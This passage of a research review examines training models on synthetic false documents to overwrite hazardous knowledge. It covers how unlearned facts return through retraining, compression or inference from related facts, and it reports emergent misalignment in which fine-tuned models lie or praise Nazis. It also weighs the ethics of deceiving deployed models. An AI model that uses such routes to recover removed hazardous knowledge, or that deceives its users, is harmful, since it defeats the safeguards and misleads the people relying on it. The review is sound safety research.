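A neuron supports the answer if A is positive and opposes it if A is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neurons supporting "350" contribute 10 and those opposing it contribute −2, for a sum of 8. Unlearning could reduce the sum to 1 by cutting the support to 3, which would erase much of the fact. It could also reduce the sum to 1 by leaving the support at 10 and increasing the opposition to −9. The model's answer would be about equally weak either way, but the second change would leave the original support intact.

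In Yang and colleagues' experiments with facts about celebrities, most unlearning methods increased opposition more than they reduced support. When the researchers retrained the unlearned Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts, it correctly answered questions about 18% to 68% of the others, depending on the method, up from none just before retraining. Some facts also returned after training on ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities. This recovery may be partly guesswork, because people can often guess facts such as a celebrity's country.

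They then added a penalty to stop opposition from growing, which reduced recovery after the same retraining to 15%. This makes suppression a more convincing explanation for why the facts return. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement after SDF. If the neurons that supported 350°F before training still supported it afterwards, that would mean the falsehood had covered the original fact rather than replaced it.

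Fine-tuning can also hide facts that nobody meant to remove. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and tracked well-known facts that the training didn't mention. When the new facts were random details about invented people, accuracy on the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Accuracy then partly recovered as training continued, even though the old facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data, before slowly declining again.

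Palit and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the change in the activations for each old fact, a, into two parts:

Δhₐ = Δh̄ + εₐ

The first part, Δh̄, is a shift shared by all the old facts. It pushes the model towards the new answers but leaves the old facts distinguishable from one another, so it hides them without erasing them. The second part, εₐ, is specific to each fact, builds up slowly and causes lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared shift from a small model trained on invented biographies, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

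The old facts didn't always return on their own. When OLMo learned the manufacturers of real products, accuracy on them kept falling. Unlike the details about invented people, the manufacturer facts followed a pattern, because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company. The shared shift therefore kept helping the model, and training never reversed it. When Palit and colleagues removed the dominant part of each weight change, most of the old facts came back. A model can therefore appear to have permanently lost knowledge when most of it is still there.

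Overwriting a fact might erase more of it than this kind of accidental forgetting does. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model of memory, a new fact changes an old one more when the two have similar keys, the internal patterns that the model uses to look facts up. Two claims about the best temperature for a cake have nearly the same key, so training on 450°F should strongly affect the memory of 350°F, and not just through a shared shift. A prompt about an old family recipe or a bakery's maintenance budget would have a less similar key and could still lead to the original fact, as the retrieval account predicts. But Palit and colleagues never trained their models to contradict an old fact, so this is only an extrapolation.

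*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that original facts can disappear from edited weights. It followed facts changed by three editing methods, including ROME, through later training on other tasks. The edits faded more easily than the models' ordinary knowledge, but the models rarely returned to the original answer. The evidence is too weak to support the study's conclusion that ROME is good at erasing the earlier fact, because the study examined only the first token of each answer and didn't use training designed to bring the original back. Xie and colleagues had found that edited models often return to the original answer in some contexts.

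### What compression can bring back

Companies often compress a model before release so that it needs less memory. A common method rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, so that it can be stored in four bits. If unlearning changes a weight by much less than the distance between levels, rounding usually cancels the change.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates that unlearning spread across the 8 billion weights of a Llama model changes each one by about 0.000002. Compression rounds the weights to fixed levels that are at least about 0.0008 apart, nearly 400 times the size of that change, so rounding can erase it. The paper cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that reported recovery of up to 83% of the unlearned knowledge after compression.

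Their own results are much less dramatic. The Llama model scored 76.3% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning, and the table shows its scores after unlearning with six existing methods.

| Method | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Global gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| Surgical gradient ascent | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GU+SimNPO | 23.0% | 23.0% |
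| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% |

The largest increase in this test was five points, about a tenth of what that method had removed. Sadhu and colleagues describe the usual increase as higher, at six to seven points. The largest in their main results was 13 points, for a Qwen model on cybersecurity questions.

Rounding may restore less than their argument suggests because some weights lie very close to the boundary between two levels. A tiny change can push one of these weights across, and rounding then enlarges that change to a whole level. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, these rare large changes make up, on average, for the small ones that rounding cancels. Rounding would then make unlearning noisier without fully reversing it.

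None of the six methods implants a coherent falsehood, so it isn't clear how well SDF would survive compression. If rounding cancelled its changes, the weights would move back towards those that produced the original fact. Developers who release a compressed model should therefore test that version as well as the full one. Sadhu and colleagues also propose a remedy that confines unlearning to a small part of the network and makes each change there large enough to survive rounding. With this remedy, the model's score on the biology questions fell from 43% to 39% after compression.

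### Working the fact out again

A model might lose a fact completely and still be able to derive it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, and could infer from this that they are siblings.

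They call a set of facts that together imply the target a supporting path. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact, so they define its confidence as

C(P) = min u(t)

where u(t) is the model's confidence in each fact t on the path P. Deep unlearning, as they define it, requires the model's confidence to be low both in the target and in every path that supports it.

Wang, Niu and colleagues made two models unlearn the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, and scored how far those paths had weakened, from 0 (as strong as before) to 1 (fully broken). When Qwen3.5-27B unlearned only the target facts, the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 across five methods, which means that much of the supporting knowledge was damaged too. For Gemma4-31B, the range was 0.11 to 0.57.

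Those results come from training all the weights. When the researchers trained only a small add-on to Qwen with LoRA, as most SDF experiments do, the highest score for unlearning just the targets was 0.11. Some scores were negative, meaning the model's confidence in the supporting facts had increased. SDF might therefore leave much of the supporting knowledge in place, unless the SDF documents contradict that knowledge. However, the scores measure whether the model retains the supporting facts, not whether it uses them to work out the target.

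Removing all the supporting facts with two of the methods fully broke Gemma's paths, but it also reduced the model's scores on neighbouring facts and on a reasoning test to zero. A more selective approach removes just enough supporting facts to break every path the researchers found, favouring those in which the model has less confidence. With the same two methods, this approach weakened Gemma's paths, raising its path scores from about 0.56 to 0.70, and left its knowledge of neighbouring facts almost unchanged. On Qwen, it weakened the paths much more but also did more damage to knowledge of neighbouring facts.

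How well a fact is connected to others affects whether it survives unlearning, but the direction of the effect depends on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how closely each prompt was linked to other knowledge about Harry Potter or US senators. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After training on generic replacement answers, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the target facts, models recalled well-connected facts less often, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25.

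Training on generic answers resembles overwriting more than gradient ascent does. If SDF behaves similarly, well-connected facts should be the most likely to survive it, which fits the earlier prediction that isolated facts are easier to overwrite than facts that many others depend on. But a fact's connections are a rough guide at best, because even their strongest correlation with recall after training on generic answers, 0.33, explains only about a tenth of the variation.

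Hazardous facts are often connected to many other facts, and much of this supporting knowledge is ordinary chemistry or biology that developers want the model to keep. A capable model could use it to work out a fact it had lost, much as it could infer from baking times that 450°F is too hot. To prevent that, developers would have to remove or falsify some of the supporting knowledge too.

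## What training falsehoods costs in truthfulness and coherence

After SDF, models score about as well on general benchmarks as they did before. The side effects that researchers have found are mostly confined to subjects near the falsehood. Some related beliefs change, the model brings up the implanted topic in answers where it doesn't belong, and the falsehood contradicts things the model still gets right. Training on wrong answers in conversations can do far more damage, including misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, but it isn't clear how much of this applies to SDF.

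### Neighbouring beliefs and the gap between true and false

*What happens when you train models on false facts* measured how far a falsehood disturbs a model's other beliefs. The study used two small Llama 3 models and three egregious falsehoods: the cake instructions (40,000 synthetic documents), the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 (60,000), and the claim that calculations give different results in different places (80,000). A truth probe then estimated the probability that various statements were true.

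One set contained 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table gives the average probability for the true statements and for the false ones, and the gap between them (some gaps look slightly off because of rounding).

| Training text | True statements, 8B model | False statements, 8B model | Gap, 8B model | Gap, 3B model |
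|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| False cake instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| False claim about calculations | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | not tested |

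Training on each of the three falsehoods narrowed the gap, by an average of 0.15 in the larger model and 0.08 in the smaller one. Training on booking dialogues or assistant conversations left it unchanged, but ordinary maths problems narrowed it by 0.13, so much of the effect may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text. In the larger model, the gap also shrank as the number of documents grew, so the study can't separate the effect of more absurd falsehoods from that of more documents.

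The study describes this as a loss of truth-tracking, which seems too strong. Even in the worst case, the probe averaged 0.70 for true statements and 0.03 for false ones, so it could still separate most of them. The study also used only probes, so it doesn't show that the models answered ordinary questions less truthfully.

The same study tested whether the falsehoods spread to related beliefs. For each falsehood, it used 20 statements that the falsehood would make more likely, 20 that contradicted those, and 20 unrelated ones. For example, a new dwarf planet would make it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. In the smaller model, training on the cake documents raised the probability of the falsehood by 0.53 and of its consequences by 0.27. In the larger model, the probability of the falsehood rose by 0.38, while that of its consequences fell by 0.02. Only the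 claim about calculations clearly spread in the larger model, where the probability of its consequences rose by 0.16 and that of their opposites fell by 0.26.

This spread is only partly harmful, because a model that believes a falsehood should also accept what follows from it. The larger cake model mostly didn't accept those implications. But the changes in the smaller model's beliefs about unrelated subjects were harmful.

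A confident starting belief gave little protection. Among the consequences, the statements with the lowest starting probabilities rose most and those with the highest fell most (the rank correlation between starting probability and change was −0.67). Some of this is unavoidable, because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. But unrelated statements showed no such trend, so noise in the probe is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

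### Intrusion on unrelated questions

SDF uses the masked tag and ordinary web pages to stop models from bringing up the implanted topic where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues measured this problem with questions at three distances from the topic. For the falsehood about the motor neurone disease drug, the questions ranged from how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases to how to make committee votes in a novel emotionally moving. Asked about the novel, one model wrote a scene in which a doctor who had lost her sister to the disease reviews the drug's trial results.

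The test counts any mention of the topic, whether the details are true or false, so it measures how prominent the topic has become, not what the model believes about it. Prominence may also explain another result. Models that were told recent training had taught them something false, and were asked what it was, sometimes named the implanted topic. They did so about equally often when told that the training had taught them something true.

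The web pages reduced the intrusions, and the tag reduced them further. Other remedies were less satisfactory:

- Cutting the number of synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 strongly reduced intrusions but weakened belief in the falsehood.
- Training the model to predict the tag, instead of leaving it out of the loss, also weakened belief.
- Penalising changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text helped only when the penalty was very large, and it worked less well than the tag.

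The tag and the web pages don't fully remove the problem. In the cake example, the remaining intrusions would be a nuisance. With a hazardous topic, a student who asks an innocent chemistry question might receive a false claim about a toxin, and the answer would also draw attention to a subject developers wanted to keep out of the conversation.

### How one falsehood leads to others

The falsehood that gravity weakens with the cube of distance shows why contradictions are hard to avoid. Near the Earth's surface, falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the surface is. Under the true law, its acceleration towards the Earth is therefore 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The time it takes to complete a circular orbit of radius r with acceleration a is

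T = 2π√(r/a)

This gives about 27 days, the Moon's actual orbital period. Under the cube law, the acceleration would be 9.8/60³, which is 60 times smaller, so the orbit would take √60 times as long, or about 211 days.

A model that adopts the cube law therefore can't consistently keep all four of these claims: the acceleration at the surface, the Moon's distance, the orbit formula and the 27-day orbit. Giving up any of them adds another falsehood, which has its own consequences. For example, if the model gives up the distance, the cube law and a 27-day orbit would put the Moon about 22 Earth radii away instead of 60. The Moon would then look nearly three times as wide in the sky, unless it were also much smaller than astronomers think.

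Probability theory puts a number on the minimum damage. Let F be the cube law and A₁ to A₄ the four true claims. Since they can't all be true together, coherent probabilities must satisfy

P(F) ≤ [1 − P(A₁)] + [1 − P(A₂)] + [1 − P(A₃)] + [1 − P(A₄)]

To be coherent, a model that gives the cube law a probability of 90% must give the four true claims an average probability of at most 77.5%. If it gives each of them 99%, it can give the cube law at most 4%.

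But the training loss rewards the model for predicting the documents, whether or not its probabilities are coherent, and the model can predict them while its knowledge of the Moon stays the same. The model will probably become inconsistent. The one that Wang and colleagues trained on this falsehood used the cube law in one context and rejected it in another. Developers can make the story more coherent by writing some of the repairs into the universe context, such as an invented mechanism that keeps the year at its usual length, but this adds another false claim about physics.

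A falsehood about a single event requires fewer other facts to change. If a golfer had turned down a contract he actually accepted, some news reports and tournament results would have to be wrong, but no law of nature would have to change. Hazardous facts are more like the gravity example, so developers who want to preserve related ordinary science will have to accept some contradictions.

### General ability and safety

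Wang and colleagues tested SDF models on general knowledge, science, maths, truthfulness, social bias and following instructions. They found no substantial effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B. For the toxin and the illegal drug, they tested college chemistry with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found no drop in performance.

The chemistry result is weaker evidence than it sounds. That part of MMLU has only 100 questions, so chance could easily hide a drop of five points, and few of the questions are likely to depend on the facts that the documents falsified. The score would probably also stay stable if the falsehood were isolated from the rest of what the model knows about chemistry, in which case the model would have kept its ability but become less coherent.

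Safety fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90, on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests. If the score is the share of requests the model handles safely, the unsafe share rose from 4% to 10%. Fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop, because it can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Training another copy of the model on the same number of true, harmless documents would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the falsehoods.

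GPT-4o mini lost much more ability, and Wang and colleagues think the training format was most likely the reason. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only conversations and trained only on the assistant's replies, so the researchers presented each document as a reply to a user message containing only a tag. This implanted the falsehoods more strongly than ordinary SDF but did more damage. The explanation is plausible, since the format teaches an assistant to answer a meaningless message with a newspaper article or a textbook page. But they didn't train the same model both ways, so GPT-4o mini might instead be more easily damaged by training.

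### Misbehaviour after training on wrong answers

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave on subjects outside that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, which trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

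Training on wrong advice has a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused significant misalignment, more than training on insecure code did.

Later studies tried other models and subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on subtly harmful professional advice, and comparison models on good advice from the same fields. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used wrong advice on more everyday matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used wrong answers with no harmful content. The studies used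 different questions and judges, so the percentages in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Wrong answers used in training | Models | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Medical, legal or security advice | Four models, 7 to 27 billion weights | 17% to 35% |
| *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* | Advice on cars, careers or education | OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | Over 40% |
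| *Activation Oracles* | Medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, half diluted with ordinary chat | Two models, 8 and 9 billion weights | 18% in one case, negligible in the other five |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Solutions to school maths problems | Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 4% to over 60% |

The comparison models in Vetter and colleagues' study gave at most one misaligned answer in 240 (0.42%), so fine-tuning on these subjects is not enough to cause the problem.

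Bad medical advice can hurt someone, so experiments that train models on it are weak evidence about harmless falsehoods, such as a wrong baking temperature for a cake. The experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closer. They had a model answer questions wrongly and then rewrite its answers three times to make them worse. Another model sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. If the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, an answer at the mildest level might be Madrid, while one at the worst level might be that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest level to over 60% after training on the worst. The more a model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it was afterwards, with correlations above 0.7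 in all four subjects.

Those correlations don't show that disbelief is the cause, because the least believable answers were also the most absurd. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by contrast, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Neither study tested why, but a subtle error may look more like deliberate deception in advice that people might follow, while in harmless trivia only an absurd answer looks deliberate.

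These side effects are also hard to predict from the training data. In experiments on single false facts by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, one automatic filter flagged at most 2.2% of the training answers as harmful and another flagged at most 1.2%, though the same filters flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. For the two facts they checked, the trained models' general knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original model's, but their instruction-following scores were five to eight points below those of models trained on the true version.

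### Why documents may do less harm than wrong advice

In a chat-style example, a user asks for help and the assistant gives a wrong answer. This trains the model to act as an assistant that misleads people, and the model may then mislead people in other contexts too. In SDF, the falsehood appears in a text such as a cookery textbook or an oven manual. The model learns to predict what such texts contain, which needn't change how it treats users. If it comes to believe the falsehood, it can repeat it without being dishonest.

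The clearest support comes from the 12 false facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues implanted both by instruction and through a coherent story. The story caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of questions and for 11 on the other, although the difference was tiny for some facts. SDF should share some of this advantage, because its universe contexts also provide a coherent story. But the team didn't test SDF, and the training data for both methods consisted of questions and answers.

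The team found a link between misalignment and a surviving preference for the original fact. If that preference causes the misalignment, the original fact's remaining influence is itself a safety problem, and the most implausible falsehoods would be the riskiest to implant. A falsehood the model fully accepts would cause less of this misbehaviour but should distort more of what the model knows about related facts.

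Experiments with other kinds of content also suggest that the format of the training data matters. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared political opinions trained through conversations with factual claims trained through synthetic documents. The opinions affected the models' behaviour on a separate test of gender bias, but the factual claims didn't affect behaviour on other tasks. Because the content differed along with the format, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

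Vetter and colleagues kept the content more constant. They collected web pages about subjects such as villains and domination, and trained models to produce the pages as replies. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, in a case where about a third of all answers were incoherent. When they instead trained models on questions and answers that another model had written from the same pages, misalignment reached 10.8%, with far fewer incoherent answers. The difference could come from the question-and-answer structure or from the machine-written style. SDF documents are machine-written too, so only the first explanation is reassuring about SDF.

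Documents about AI can also affect a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training on text about misaligned AI systems can make a model more misaligned. Most documents used for overwriting seem less likely to have this effect, because they are about subjects like cakes or chemistry and don't describe how an AI behaves. Developers should still keep stories about deceptive AI systems out of them.

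The emergent misalignment studies apply more directly to other ways of giving false answers. Russinovich's models, for example, learned subtly wrong replies to hazardous requests, which resemble bad advice much more than false textbooks do. However, he trained the models to give these replies only after someone had removed their refusals.

### Why the measured costs differ so much

Ordinary text in the training mix probably explains part of the difference. Half of the data in *Activation Oracles* was ordinary conversation, and five of its six models showed negligible misalignment. Slocum and colleagues also use ordinary text for half of the documents in their version of SDF.

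However, dilution can hide misbehaviour without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code. SDF uses a masked tag to teach a model to behave differently when the tag is present. Researchers should therefore repeat their safety tests with the tag, and with prompts that look like the synthetic documents, before concluding that SDF has no wider effect.

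The choice of test also matters. Several of these studies used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Wang and colleagues found no substantial change in the scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 47.4% for the misaligned models in the original experiment. But their own model, trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, showed no loss on TruthfulQA and still gave some misaligned answers when the question mentioned fishing or the sea.

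*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) likewise found that the two problems can occur separately. After training on medical data, 7 of its 12 models showed both emergent misalignment and lower truthfulness. Larger models tended to lose more truthfulness (correlation 0.72). Models with over 200 billion weights consistently became misaligned, while those under 70 billion didn't. This conflicts with the table above, where much smaller models often misbehaved, perhaps because the tests were different. The effect of size also means that SDF, which did little harm to a model with 70 billion weights, might do more to the largest ones.

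Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful even when it isn't meant to teach falsehoods. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) fine-tuned models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and their truthfulness fell about as much as it did after training on the same amount of text from Reddit. A study that compares an SDF model only with the model before fine-tuning could therefore attribute this general effect to the falsehood.

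A broad benchmark has the opposite weakness of missing local damage. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If a falsehood about gravity spoiled the answers to 20 of them, the overall score would fall by only 0.14 percentage points, too little to notice. The same damage would be obvious in a test of 50 questions about orbits, tides and satellites. The probing study tested closer to the falsehood and found changes, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested further away and found very little, so the two results don't really conflict.

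Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained on one or a few falsehoods. If each falsehood made the model miss a different 20 MMLU questions, 100 falsehoods would make it miss 2,000, and its score would fall by about 14 points. Falsehoods about one hazardous field would probably affect many of the same questions, so the total might be much smaller, but most of the errors would then be about that field's ordinary science. Researchers could test this by implanting increasing numbers of falsehoods about a harmless subject and comparing the model's answers to ordinary questions about it with those of a copy trained on the same number of true documents.

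## Whether developers should train falsehoods into deployed models

Even if overwriting worked perfectly and damaged nothing else, developers would be misleading their own model and, through it, some of its users. After Wang and colleagues published their results in 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit publicly debated this with Samuel Marks, who had proposed the project.

### Kulveit's objections and Marks's replies

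Kulveit argued that the method is broadly a bad idea because it sets developers and models against each other, could make models paranoid and distressed, and is brittle. To explain the brittleness, he compared a model trained this way to a Soviet party member who learns the propaganda in *Pravda* and repeats it when expected to, perhaps without believing it. A model may also notice that a document sounds machine-written and realise on reflection that its claims are lies.

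Marks accepted the first two objections, but only for models that a company deploys widely. He thought that if models have preferences, violating those of many copies is worse than violating those of a few in a laboratory. A company may also someday need a deployed model to believe a sincere statement, such as an offer of a deal. He considered that trust already lost with research models, because researchers routinely tell them falsehoods, such as that they need a maths problem solved in order to rob a bank.

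Kulveit doubted that developers could keep deployed models separate from models used in experiments. Some experiments are informative only if the model can't distinguish them from ordinary use, and distrust that arises in these experiments could spread to deployed models. Marks partly conceded this, writing that a deployed model might suspect it is in a test and that it is risky to promise honesty to one group while lying freely to a neighbouring one.

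Responding to the concern about brittleness, Marks said that SDF trains the model on text that looks like web pages, rather than training the assistant to repeat a claim. The assistant then asserts the claim without having practised it. When his team told models about the technique and asked for the truth, the models couldn't pick out the implanted beliefs. Kulveit agreed that this was an empirical question. But he added that developers have trained some models to say that they have no goals or self-awareness, and that reasoning can sometimes lead those models to doubt that claim.

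Later evidence supports each of them in part. The *Pravda* comparison fits the model that used the false law of gravity and rejected it in a critique, but not the model that kept asserting that the Kansas amendment had passed. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs. Falsehoods about hazardous topics would probably fall in between. Kulveit was mainly worried about models more capable than these.

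### Telling the model

Marks thought disclosure would remove most of the harm. Developers could tell a model that some of its training data was false without saying which parts. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will include some false information so that anyone planning to build a weapon is more likely to fail or be caught. He suggested that most people wouldn't feel very wronged by this and would still trust the professor on other matters.

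Wang and colleagues also urge caution about using SDF outside research. They recommend that a company that uses it on a widely deployed model tell the model and announce the decision publicly. One reason is that nobody knows whether models have preferences that matter morally, and current models often express discomfort when asked about being taught false knowledge. Another is that models that expect people to alter their beliefs may stop trusting what people tell them.

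Kulveit replied that disclosure could make the problem worse. Pretraining text and user messages will contain lies and propaganda whatever developers do, but developers choose fine-tuning data carefully. That data and the system prompt are the closest things a model has to direct instruction. If a model learns that its developers sometimes lie in fine-tuning data, it learns that its most privileged source of information may be corrupt, and it might come to distrust everything. Kulveit noted that AI models had written most of the passage making this argument, and took that as a sign that current AI characters want a channel they can trust.

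Marks then asked whether Kulveit would object as strongly if developers mixed the same documents into pretraining. SDF documents imitate pretraining text, so the boundary between the two channels is less clear than Kulveit's argument requires. Marks also proposed a narrower disclosure, in which developers would say that they had added false virology textbooks and no other misleading data. That might protect trust on other subjects, but nobody seems to have tested it.

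Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* defends training models on false information about dangerous topics. It argues that the practice would not be deceptive if developers told the model that some of this information is false, and that the model's uncertainty would still provide most of the protection. It also suggests informing some copies of the model and letting them object or negotiate.

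However, a disclosure may not make the model much less certain. When Wang and colleagues told models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, the models' belief in the falsehoods fell only slightly on the hardest test. A developer might welcome this, because the disclosure wouldn't undo the overwriting. But a model that still believes the falsehood is still misled, so it is hard to see how the disclosure makes the practice honest. A model that did become uncertain could warn users that its answers on the topic are unreliable, which would be more honest but would also alert an attacker.

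### Users who need the right answer

The virology professor's announcement wouldn't help a student who later becomes a doctor and remembers one of the false lessons. A doctor treating a poisoning, or a safety officer dealing with a spill, might ask an overwritten model about a toxin. If the model refused, they would look elsewhere, but they may well act on a fluent wrong answer meant to fool an attacker.

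Refusals would prevent some of this harm, since a model trained on falsehoods can still refuse direct requests for dangerous help. But doctors and safety officers are more likely to ask about symptoms, storage or decontamination, and a model will usually answer those questions. Developers could try to falsify only the details needed to make the toxin, but the measured side effects of implanted falsehoods are strongest on closely related subjects, which are the ones these people ask about.

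Even a rare error could matter, because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 10,000 legitimate questions about a topic for every one from an attacker. If the falsehood distorts 0.1% of the legitimate answers, honest users receive ten distorted answers for every question an attacker asks. Stopping one attacker might still be worth that, since an attack could kill many people, but a developer would need to measure the error rate before deciding. Researchers could collect real questions from doctors and safety officers and compare the overwritten model's answers with the original model's.

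A company may also want to give accurate answers to a vetted biosecurity laboratory. Overwriting changes the weights for every user, so the company would have to keep a second model for such customers. Russinovich's approach avoids some of these problems because his models are meant to give wrong answers only after someone has removed their refusals.

### Honesty rules for models and developers

Companies' published guidelines, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, say that models should be honest with the people they talk to. An overwritten model could follow such a rule and still mislead a doctor, because if it believes the falsehood, repeating it is an honest mistake.

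*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) instead defines an AI "lie" as a falsehood that is actively selected for. By that definition, the overwritten model's answer is a lie whatever the model believes, because its developers chose the falsehood and trained the model to state it. This definition suits the case better, since the answer misleads the doctor just as much whether or not the model believes it.

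Any remaining influence from the true knowledge also casts doubt on the model's honesty. A model that states a false temperature but can still identify it as false is closer to lying than one that fully believes it. Developers who want the model to be sincere therefore have a reason to make it believe the falsehood more deeply.

Rules about how developers should treat models are much less settled. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests that a company reserve a special pair of tags for statements it wants a model to trust, and promise not to deceive any model with a statement between them. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages, log every use and report on compliance each quarter. The promise would have two exceptions. Pretraining data may contain false statements between the tags, so that the model gets an accurate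 picture of how people discuss the tags, and the company may test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained those models to expect this.

Outside the tags, the draft mainly forbids deceptive offers of cooperation. It leaves open what to do about beliefs that developers implant by fine-tuning, which a model may be unable to reason through normally. Forethought tentatively suggests that developers should implant only beliefs they would be allowed to state to a model that doesn't know the policy. That would probably permit a false claim about a toxin, since the claim isn't an offer. Redwood Research likewise thinks false information about dangerous topics is different enough from negotiation that a simple policy could allow it while forbidding deception in negotiations.

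Both proposals protect the model's trust in deals with people. Neither protects the doctor.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also limit hazardous knowledge without teaching falsehoods, most directly by filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that first searched each document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version, used only in the last phase of pretraining, sent those documents to a small classifier, which approved some.

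Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate one, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a much smaller model trained for the purpose. Accuracy on the hazardous proxy questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

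(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. Some of the remaining advantage may come from questions that give away their answers. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether later training could restore the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, prevented this, although no combination of safeguards withstood every attack they tried. They point out that a filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt can be helpful when a company keeps the weights private. The company could give trusted users a model connected to a database of dual-use knowledge, and give everyone else the same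 model without the database. The doctor could then get a correct answer, with a source to check.

### Knowledge that developers can switch off

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a company that wants different versions for different customers has to pretrain each one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get many versions from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to each layer, one for each kind of dual-use knowledge. The output of such a layer is

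h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input and Eᵢ is one of its modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A large core module for general knowledge always stays on.

When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both help predict the text. The virology module learns from every batch of these papers, while the rest of the network learns from only some of them (half, in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and developers can remove it by switching the module off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of modules switched on or off.

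Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio:

CR = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the tested model's loss on some text, ℓ₀ is the final loss of an ordinary model trained on everything, and L⁻¹ gives the training step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

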